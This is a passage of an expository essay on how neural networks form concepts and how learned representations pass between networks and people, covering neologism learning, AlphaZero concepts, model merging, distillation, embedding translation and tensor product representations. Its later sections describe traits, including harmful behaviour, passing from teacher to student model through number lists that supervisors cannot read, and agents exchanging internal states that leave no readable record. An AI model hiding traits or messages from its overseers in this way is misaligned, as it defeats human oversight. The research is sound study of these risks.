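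Both experiments convey human concepts to a machine, while a third tries to convey a machine's concept to people, using a word for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. When asked for answers that were "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma gave ones it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Gemma refused a request for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, which fits the low scores it often gave its refusals. The researchers still had to work out what the word meant from such examples.

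A later paper suggests that the model can help with this. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, each word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. The word for long answers closed only 36%, while the other six each closed at least 95%.

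The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant. It had seen examples but no definitions, yet it described the wrong-answer word as one for answers that lack complete or meaningful content. To test such descriptions, the researchers substituted them for the words in prompts. Descriptions that another model, Gemini, compiled from Gemma's replies to a dozen questions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the first single-word synonym Gemma offered closed only 25%. The 83% may slightly overstate Gemma's self-knowledge, because Gemini could also see the style of Gemma's replies. The researchers suspect that this happened with a word that made Gemma overuse "like".

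Some of the synonyms made little sense to people, and the team calls these machine-only synonyms. For the single-sentence word, Gemma gave "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 to 4. Like the phrases that Emergence's agents coined, machine-only synonyms are familiar English used in ways an outsider wouldn't guess.

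People could already name most of the concepts in these experiments. This makes the results easy to score, but they provide less evidence about concepts that nobody can name. One word came closer to naming such a concept. It stood for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property that people can define but can't see in a text. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the word, and 28% when it contained five examples instead.

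In all of this work, Gemma could read the new words but not write them, because the researchers left its output vocabulary unchanged. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) gives examples of a small model that could do both with the invented words "wug" and "wugs". The model continued "There is one wug on the left and two small" with "wugs", and it continued with "wug" when "two small" was changed to "one small".

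### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

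The team started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Any concept behind such a disagreement was unlikely to be elementary. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with inferior lines, and looked for a vector *v* as follows:

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

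Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's hidden vectors along the preferred line and an inferior one. The condition means that the preferred line always contains at least as much of the concept. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of *v* at zero. For example, if the hidden vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the first entry is enough to tell the lines apart, and *v* can point along (1, 0). An all-zero *v* would also satisfy the condition as written, so the calculation has to exclude it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

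*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, tested this approach on concepts people had already labelled. On new examples, the conditions held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 92% for a set of strategic themes, but only 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program.

The search for unlabelled concepts produced many vectors, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples. This version agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

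They then checked for novelty, keeping a concept only if its vector was easier to rebuild from directions found in AlphaZero's games than from directions found in human games. This eliminated another 27.1% of those left, and fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both stages. The novelty check compares samples of games, so it can't filter out an idea that some players know but rarely get to use.

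Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
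| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. With about four puzzles per concept at each stage, one lucky answer makes a large difference to a concept's score. The study also had no comparison group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, although the test with the machine student had one. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with players at this level, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

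A word for one of the concepts would have to cover AlphaZero's plans in both of the following puzzles. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. A later queen sacrifice worked only because the pawn's advance had weakened the position of Black's king. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero's plan included giving up a pawn near its own king to gain space.

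A chess player can explain each of the two plans in words. Schut and colleagues found it much harder to say what the plans share that makes them examples of one concept. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. If gains like this reflect real learning, people can acquire a machine's concept from examples before anyone can name it.

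### When an existing name fits

Even when a word is available, it may be the wrong one. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that people and machines can communicate through named concepts only if the same name has the same meaning, or nearly the same, for both. To make this precise, they imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each concept the person understands, such as the colour and size of an object in a picture. The person turns the knobs and watches how the machine's numbers respond. In the simplest case, where each knob can be turned without moving the others, a number *m* deserves the name "size" if it has the form

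*m* = μ(size, noise)

and meets two conditions. It must depend on no other concept, so that it stays the same when the person turns the other knobs. And as size increases, *m* must on average either always rise or always fall.

Suppose there are four sizes. A number that takes the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 meets both conditions. A number that takes the values 30, 10, 40 and 20 also depends on size alone, and a computer could recover the size from it without error. But it rises and falls as the person turns the knob, so the person may not realise that it represents size. Marconato and colleagues show that the first condition, known as disentanglement, isn't enough to make a representation interpretable, though researchers often treat it as a sign of interpretability.

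Training on labelled examples doesn't guarantee even the first condition. In one example, a network learns to report the shape and size of a small figure from pictures that always show it in the centre. When the figure appears near a corner, the numbers for shape and size also contain information about its position, which an engineer who trusted the labels would not expect.

Whether a name fits also depends on the person. "Intraepithelial", meaning within the layer of cells that lines an organ, is a useful concept for a doctor but not for most patients. Nobody had a concept that matched AlphaZero's new ones, so there was no name to transfer. But once a grandmaster has learned such a concept, researchers could name it and check whether the grandmaster and AlphaZero apply it to the same positions. The final puzzles were a rough test of this, and agreement on 24 of 51 suggests that any shared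 meaning was still partial.

### How many words are missing

People regularly coin words such as "doomscrolling", so the lack of a word for a concept may be only temporary. Language models can also handle new words if someone explains them. In *KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, models that received a definition did better on words from after their training data ended than on earlier ones. Without an explanation, new words can reduce performance. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing one word with a new near-synonym nearly halved machine translation performance on average.

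Hewitt and colleagues recommend coining words, so they could accept most of this. But "doomscrolling" was easy to adopt because people were already doing it and one sentence can define it. Nobody has a one-sentence definition of AlphaZero's concept. The number of candidates is also a problem. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had far more working entries than any English dictionary. Most of them presumably don't need their own word, but someone would have to find the ones that do.

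A more serious objection is that networks trained on human text may learn mostly human concepts. A language model has to predict what people write, and learning the distinctions they make helps it do so. Even AlphaZero, which never saw a human game, learned many concepts that chess players would recognise. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations.

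That is good evidence that learned concepts overlap with human ones, but it doesn't show how many fall outside the overlap, because the study's probes could find only concepts the researchers already had in mind. Automated labels for dictionary entries don't show this either, because a language model asked for a label will produce some English phrase whether or not a good one exists.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines outperform people at more tasks. Better performance alone doesn't imply this, since a machine can also win by calculating further with familiar concepts. The concepts that Schut and colleagues found often combined known chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. So far, the evidence seems to fit a large shared vocabulary of concepts with some useful exceptions, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many there are.

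### Knowledge that people can't state either

People also know things that they can't put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face among a million without being able to say how. In an earlier book, he described how cyclists keep their balance. For a given tilt, they steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. As with the feature in the past-tense network, what they have learned can be described exactly, but no one thinks in terms of that description.

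People pass on tacit knowledge by demonstration and practice. Polanyi pointed out that a witness who can't describe a face may still convey it to the police by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. The grandmasters similarly learned from AlphaZero's solutions without being given a description of the concept.

A network is in some ways easier to learn from than a human expert. Researchers can record all its activations, search them for a direction, and select examples that match it, which nobody can do with a chess master's intuition. But an apprentice can often guess what the master is paying attention to, because they have much the same senses. People have less basis for guessing what a network is responding to. Schut and colleagues suggest, for instance, that AlphaZero puts less weight than people do on how much each piece is worth.

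Hewitt and colleagues note that chess players developed terms such as "fork" and "pin" by playing and studying games together and discussing them at length. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could not develop terms this way, because each worked on a different set of concepts and had nobody to discuss them with.

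## Passing learned representations from one network to another

The grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's concepts from its solutions because they couldn't use its vectors. Another neural network can take a vector as input, but it will usually compute the wrong thing from it. English speakers can understand the same sentence because they all learned roughly the same words and grammar. For a second network to use a hidden vector correctly, its own vectors need the same number of entries, in the same order and on the same scale, and its later weights have to treat each direction as the first network's do. A copy of the first network meets all of these conditions, but a network trained from a different random start, even with the same design and data, usually matches only the number of entries.

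### Neurons in a different order

Suppose network A has a hidden neuron for cats followed by one for dogs, while network B, trained on the same pictures, has them in the reverse order. A's vector for a cat might be (0.9, 0.1). If someone copies that vector into B, B will classify the cat as a dog.

Nothing in training prevents this, as Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, explain. Swapping two hidden neurons has no effect on the output as long as each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. In matrix form, a network stays the same if

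*W*₁ becomes *PW*₁, *b*₁ becomes *Pb*₁, and *W*₂ becomes *W*₂*P*ᵀ

Here *W*₁ and *b*₁ are the weights and constants that produce the hidden layer, *W*₂ holds the weights applied to that layer's output, and *P* reorders the neurons. The nonlinear step applies the same function to every neuron, so reordering them this way doesn't change the network's output, although most rotations would. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings, and the random initial weights determine which one training reaches.

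Researchers can often find a matching order afterwards. Ainsworth and colleagues ran the same inputs through both networks and paired each neuron in A with one in B so that the paired activations agreed as closely as possible overall. A second method compares only the weights and takes seconds to a few minutes. After reordering B, they mixed its weights with A's in different proportions. For two image classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, every mixture worked about as well as the originals. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the mixtures still performed worse than the originals.

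Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed networks that no reordering could reconcile, so the method depends on the kinds of solution training tends to find. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) found a much bigger drop in performance after merging than Ainsworth and colleagues had reported. Reordering therefore seems to account for only part of the difference between two training runs.

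### Copies and students

Copying weights avoids the problem. Developers train large models on many processors, with the same weights on each but different text. Each copy calculates how its text would change every weight, the program averages the changes, and all the copies apply the average. With two copies, for example, if one calculates an increase of 0.02 to weight 4,117 from French text and the other calculates 0.04 from a chemistry textbook, both add 0.03. Averaging makes sense only because each weight has the same function in every copy.

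In his 2023 lecture *Two Paths to Intelligence*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that thousands of copies of a model can each train on different data and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their connection strengths. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to use sentences. Hinton puts the content of a sentence at around a hundred bits, whereas copies of a network can exchange billions of numbers. This comparison somewhat overstates the networks' advantage, because many of those numbers hardly change. A sentence can also pass on one chosen fact, whereas nobody knows how to separate the averaged changes into individual facts.

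If two networks have different designs, one can still learn from the other's outputs. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean called this distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A student network trains to reproduce all of a teacher's probabilities, including those for answers the teacher thinks are wrong. The teacher's probability for answer *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / (exp(*z*₁/*T*) + exp(*z*₂/*T*) + …)

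where *z*ᵢ is its score for that answer and *T*, the temperature, is a number that the researcher chooses. Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph of a car and gives scores of 10 to "car", 4 to "lorry" and 0 to "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005, so the student learns little except that the picture shows a car. At a temperature of 5 they are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09, and the student also learns that cars look more like lorries than like carrots.

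A student can learn from these small probabilities about classes that are missing from its training examples. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits that they used to train a student. It could learn about 3s only from the probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits. After they corrected the student's general tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

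Distillation requires both networks to accept the same inputs and choose from the same list of answers, but their hidden layers can differ completely. The student learns the teacher's behaviour but develops its own hidden vectors to produce it.

### Translations and anchors

Network A's hidden vectors have to be converted before network B can use them. The direct way is to run the same items through both networks and fit a matrix of weights that turns A's vector for each item into B's. Each pair of networks needs its own matrix. For vectors with 768 entries, the matrix has about 590,000 weights, and determining them without further assumptions takes at least 768 pairs of vectors.

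Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting anything. They choose a list of items, called anchors, and describe every other item by its similarity to each anchor:

*r*(*x*) = (cos(*x*, *a*₁), cos(*x*, *a*₂), …)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Rotating or rescaling the whole space leaves these angles unchanged. In the following invented example, B's space is A's space rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size, and the anchors are "dog" and "truck".

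| Item | Vector in A | Vector in B | Similarity to "dog" and "truck" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, −2) | 1, 0 |
| truck | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 0, 1 |
| wolf | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.56, −1.92) | 0.96, 0.28 |

If B received A's raw vector for "wolf", the vector would have a similarity of 0.96 to B's vector for "truck" and −0.28 to its vector for "dog". But both networks produce the same anchor code, so a classifier trained on A's anchor codes can also be used on B's.

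The method fails to the extent that the two spaces differ by more than a rotation and a uniform change of scale. If B's space were A's with only the second axis doubled, the code for "wolf" would be (0.86, 0.50), and a wolf would seem more like a truck than it does in A. The code also discards the length of each vector and anything about an item that its similarity to the anchors doesn't capture.

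Moschella and colleagues tested the method on separately trained language models for English, Spanish, French and Japanese. They trained a classifier on English reviews to tell good ratings from bad, using translated reviews as anchors, and then connected it to the other models. It scored 83 out of 100 for Spanish, 78 for French and 66 for Japanese, compared with 90 for English. With raw vectors, the three foreign scores were between 44 and 54, about the same as guessing. In a harder test with a thousand kinds of image, an image classifier scored 79 with its own network's codes, 45 with another network's codes, and less than 0.1 with the other network's raw vectors. Anchor codes can therefore make a classifier useful with a network it wasn't trained on, but sometimes with a large loss of accuracy.

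### Whether separate networks converge

Both translation and anchors would work better if networks arrived at similar representations by themselves. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do. They report that as vision models and language models get larger, items that are close together in one kind of model are increasingly close together in the other. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they name after Plato's ideal forms.

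Their main measure uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they find the ten pictures nearest to its picture according to the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption according to the language model, then count how many belong to the same pairs. A score of 0.135 means that the two lists share 1.35 items on average, compared with about 0.1 items by chance.

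Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size alone can raise scores like these. Longer vectors have more chance correlations, and deeper networks have more layers to compare, which raises the score because researchers usually report the best-matching pair. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the best score many times, and counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded. For one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

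In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think the agreement extends beyond near neighbours. They linked all the items in each model into a tree using the shortest possible connections, then counted the links that two models shared. This measure also increased with the models' capacity after the correction. The increase was much weaker when they also required the links' lengths to agree, but that test is demanding. At the setting they call moderate, a shared link counts for almost nothing if its length differs by 10%.

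Tests with more pictures raise more serious doubts. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that the ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 items may be only loosely related, because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million, the score for agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between pictures and text on the nearest 1% of items also held steady, which suggests that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

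Longer captions, which leave out less of the image, increased agreement, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words, well short of the agreement between two vision models. Agreement also rose with stronger language models but levelled off among recent ones, at least when Koepke and colleagues measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nonetheless calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", while accepting that there is no consensus on what models converge to. The disagreement is partly about how similar representations must be to count as convergent. When one network passes a vector to another, similarity at the level of broad categories is enough if the receiver only has to recognize that a picture shows a car, but not if it has to identify a particular car.

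*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that even complete agreement in structure would not determine what a representation is about. Suppose two networks both have a state that occurs for cats and, by mistake, for small foxes at dusk. Comparing the networks can't show whether the state represents cats or "cats or foxes at dusk". This ambiguity doesn't prevent a receiving network from responding as the sender would, but a person needs to resolve it to label the state.

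### Translating text embeddings without pairs

The case for convergence is stronger when both models work with text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between models that turn a passage of text into a single vector, without knowing how any passage looked in both. Their system, vec2vec, receives one model's vectors for a million passages and another's for a million different passages. It converts both kinds to a common code and back, and training makes it meet several demands:

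- a second network that tries to tell translated vectors from real ones should fail;
- a vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started;
- passages that were similar before translation should be similar after it.

If the two spaces had unrelated shapes, no translation could meet all of these requirements. To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's vector and looked for the nearest of 8,192 real vectors in the other space. For models with different underlying designs, the nearest vector belonged to the right passage between 82% and 100% of the time, while untranslated vectors did no better than chance. Three of the five models shared a design, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so the results among those three add little evidence.

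The shared shape was less reliable outside the Wikipedia text used for training. On medical records, translation between models with different designs found the right match 1% to 60% of the time. Even on the Wikipedia text, translation found the right match 0% to 72% of the time when one model was CLIP, which had learned from images as well as text. Training was also so unstable that the team had to run it several times and keep the best result. One translator still found 81% of matches with 50,000 vectors from the unfamiliar model, but only 1% with 10,000.

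These results matter for privacy because a company might store documents as vectors and assume that a thief couldn't read them. Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of 50 business emails into a familiar model's space, then used an existing tool to turn them back into text. A language model judged that, for some pairs of models, up to 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the email, such as a name or a lunch order. The reconstructions were rough, but they show that vectors people can't read can still leak private information.

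### Language models that exchange internal states

Language models that work together usually send each other text, so the sender must reduce a hidden vector to a single token at each step. In Llama 3 8B, each hidden vector has 4,096 entries, or about 65,000 bits at the usual 16-bit precision. A token from its vocabulary of roughly 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. The sender could be discarding information the receiver needs, though much of the vector may be useless to it.

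In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li paused one model at a middle layer, combined its vector with another model's, and let it continue. The largest gain they report across several datasets is 27% over exchanging text, with less than a quarter of the computation.

Tianyu Fu and colleagues transferred more of the sender's state in *Cache-to-Cache* (2025). As a transformer processes text, it stores vectors for every token at every layer to reuse later without processing the text again. Fu and colleagues trained a small network to convert the sender's stored vectors into the receiver's format and merge them with the receiver's own. On average, the receiver was three to five percentage points more accurate than when the sender passed it text, and it answered about twice as fast.

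The messages are large, however. Llama 3 8B stores about 131,000 bytes per token, so passing on a thousand tokens would take 131 megabytes instead of about four kilobytes of text. Each converter also works for only one sender and one receiver, so ten models that all need to exchange states would require 90 converters instead of one shared language. Anyone supervising the models would also lose a text record that they could at least try to read.

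### A trait hidden in numbers

A supervisor who can read all the text passed between two networks may still miss some of what it conveys. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student, a small version of GPT-4.1, named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another experiment, the teacher had learned harmful behaviour. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to about a tenth of ordinary questions.

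The effect usually disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. To see why, suppose a model has two weights. Its answer about numbers depends on the first alone, and its answer about animals depends on their sum. The teacher starts as a copy of the student, and training it to prefer owls adds 0.3 to its first weight and 0.4 to its second. This raises its answer about numbers by 0.3 and its answer about animals by 0.7. A student trained to match only the teacher's new answer about numbers will add 0.3 to its own first weight, which also raises its answer about animals by 0.3. In a student whose first weight had a different role, the same training would affect something else.

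Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's. They also trained a student on images of random noise to match only the extra outputs of a digit-recognising network, which had nothing to do with digits. The student learned to recognise more than half of real handwritten digits, but only if it and the teacher had started from the same weights.

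Researchers don't yet know how robust the effect is in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it has been found in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller open models. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. The experiment with digits didn't use LoRA, so this explanation presumably applies only to language models. It is harder to test on OpenAI's models because the company doesn't publish the details of its training service. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that minor changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually prevented the transfer.

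Where the effect does occur, the numbers contain no code that a careful reader could learn. When Cloud and colleagues put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model did not pick up the trait. Training on them passed on the trait only by changing weights that already matched the teacher's. Machines can therefore easily share learned representations that people cannot read, even through ordinary symbols. A reader of the Emergence agents' jargon could at least tell they had missed something, but a list such as "845, 778, 982" gives a reader no reason to look further.

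## Whether networks contain hidden symbolic structure

A language model that can turn "cats chase dogs" into "dogs are chased by cats" must somehow represent who is chasing whom, even though its hidden vectors look like unorganised lists of numbers. If it combines words with positions, much as a parse tree does, its vectors contain symbolic structure in an unfamiliar notation, which researchers may be able to translate. People were arguing about this possibility long before any network could handle such sentences well.

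### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The best-known argument that networks offer no alternative to symbols comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Jerry Fodor was a philosopher of mind, and Zenon Pylyshyn is the critic who suggested the cup of coffee to Smolensky. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
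2. The best explanation is that thoughts have constituent structure. Both thoughts consist of the same parts, and mental processes respond to the arrangement of those parts.
3. A network without such structure can't explain why thought is systematic.
4. A network with such structure merely implements a symbol system, as a computer's circuits do. The symbols then explain the thinking, and the network explains only how the brain runs them.

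They compared a mind without constituent structure to a tourist with a phrase book. The tourist may have memorised "John loves Mary" without being able to say "Mary loves John", but anyone who speaks English can say both.

Both sides agreed that an engineer could wire a network to run a symbolic program, so they disagreed about what a theory of the mind has to mention. Fodor and Pylyshyn also thought it made little difference whether a concept takes up one neuron or a pattern across many. If the patterns for "John", "loves" and "Mary" are all active, there is still no record of who loves whom.

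Systematic thought may not require structured thought. Silver and Mitchell propose that symbols describe and guide the subsymbolic processes that make up thinking, but are not components of it. If so, people might think systematically because they have learned to use sentences, whose parts they can rearrange. But a brain or a language model still has to represent those sentences, so the same question arises about whether these representations are structured.

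### How a vector can hold a structure

Smolensky denied that a network must either lack structure or merely implement a symbol system, and he rejected a similar choice that Antony and Levine offered him. He thought a network could follow rules approximately, as his circuit network followed Ohm's law. To apply this to sentences, he had to show that a vector can have constituents.

The binding problem is the difficulty of representing which features belong together. Suppose an image of a red square and a green triangle activates a network's features for red, green, square and triangle. A green square and a red triangle would activate the same four features, so the network also needs a way to bind each colour to its shape. Similarly, for a sentence, it needs a way to bind each word to its position.

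In 1990 Smolensky published a solution based on multiplication, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as subject. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, is a table of every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. To keep the example small, we can leave out the verb and choose these vectors:

cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 1), object = (1, −1)

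"Cats chase dogs" then becomes the sum of two tables, with each inner bracket as one row:

cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [[1, 1], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [1, −1]] = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

"Dogs chase cats" becomes [[1, −1], [1, 1]], which differs from the code for "Cats chase dogs". Adding only the words gives (1, 1) for both sentences. Adding the roles as well doesn't help, because cats + subject + dogs + object is (3, 1) whichever animal does the chasing. Multiplying each word by its role before adding preserves which word has which role.

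A step called unbinding recovers the fillers. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", we multiply the table by subject/2, which is (0.5, 0.5). The first row gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the second gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for cats. The dogs vector drops out because the two role vectors are perpendicular, and dividing by 2 corrects for the length of the subject vector. Multiplying by object/2 gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs.

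Recovery becomes approximate when there are more roles than the role vectors have dimensions. Suppose we add "chase" with the role (1, 0) and give each word its own row, so that the table for cats, dogs and chase is [[1, 1], [1, −1], [1, 0]]. Looking up the subject now gives (1, 0, 0.5), which is "cats" plus half of "chase". A later step that picks the strongest word would still choose "cats". The structure is still present and useful, but it is approximate because the roles interfere with each other, as features do in superposition.

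A network need not store such a table in a form that anyone would recognise. It can stretch and rotate the table's entries with further weights, as in the rotated letter code of McCoy and colleagues. Their general formula is

vector = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

where each *f* is a filler, each *r* is its role, and *W* and *b* are a table of weights and a list of constants. Whatever *W* is, replacing one filler always has the same effect. In the two-word example, changing the subject from cats to dogs adds [[−1, −1], [1, 1]], whatever the object is. A code that gave every sentence an arbitrary vector of its own would not have this property.

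In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that writing "cats chase dogs" puts the word "cats" on the page, where it can have effects, whereas the vector for cats is not physically there in the sum. They also wanted systematicity to follow from how a mind is built. Smolensky had shown that a network could be systematic, but a designer could just as easily build one that represents "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John".

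Smolensky wrote in 1990 that the learning methods of the time did not seem powerful enough for networks to learn to represent language. Nobody could yet check what a capable network would do when learning on its own. He added that even if the methods became powerful enough, someone would still have to explain how the representation worked.

### Fitting the formula to trained networks

McCoy and colleagues, with Smolensky among them, took up that task in August 2026. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

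1. The researchers decide what the fillers and roles in each input are, such as the letters of a list and their positions.
2. They fit the formula to the vectors of a trained network, adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until its output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
3. They give the network the formula's vectors in place of its own, using new inputs, and check whether it still produces the right answers.

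The formula can express only a narrow range of codes, so it usually fails if the guess about the roles is wrong. The team first tried the method on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Roles based on each letter's position from both ends worked almost perfectly for every network design. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours did worse, even though there were 729 of them to adjust instead of 21.

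A formula that ignored order failed on all three tasks. But it did fairly well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. The networks relied on order mainly when the task required it. This partly supports Fodor and McLaughlin, since the networks' design allowed a structured code but didn't guarantee one.

The team then examined seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3-27B. A language model has a separate vector for every token, so they used the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence or list, which might summarise what came before it. A second network learned to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", it made no mistakes with any of the seven models, whether it was given the model's vectors or the formula's.

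With more complicated sentences, positions counted from both ends were again the best roles. Roles based on grammar did clearly worse, even when the second network had to write out a parse tree. The vector for the full stop therefore seems to be organised more like a numbered list of words than like a parse tree.

### Replacing and editing the vectors of GPT-OSS

The full-stop experiments show what a second network can extract, but not what the language model itself uses. To test that, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting English sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. In each task, they replaced the model's vectors at all 25 layers for every part of the input that varied between problems.

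GPT-OSS was nearly as accurate with the formula's vectors as with its own. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. On syllogisms, the model was right only 76% of the time with its own vectors, so the close match there means the formula preserved a mediocre performance.

The most successful version of the formula assumed that the vector for each word represents that word and all the words before it. Each of these words had a role specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of x", combined with the role of the word whose vector contained it. The number of roles ranged from 185 for arithmetic to 3,771 for the Python programs.

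If a vector is a sum of such pairs, researchers should be able to change one pair without changing the others. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the team subtracted the formula's vector for 3 in its position and added the one for 8 in the same position. The answer should change from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Moving part of a sentence from the object to the subject worked for 98% of adjectives, 89% of prepositional phrases and 96% of relative clauses, although moving a relative clause also required the model to change the form of a verb. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

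Replacing a word usually worked almost as well when the team edited only that word's own vector. Moving a word worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors of the words after it. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector, and to spread information about its position across the sentence.

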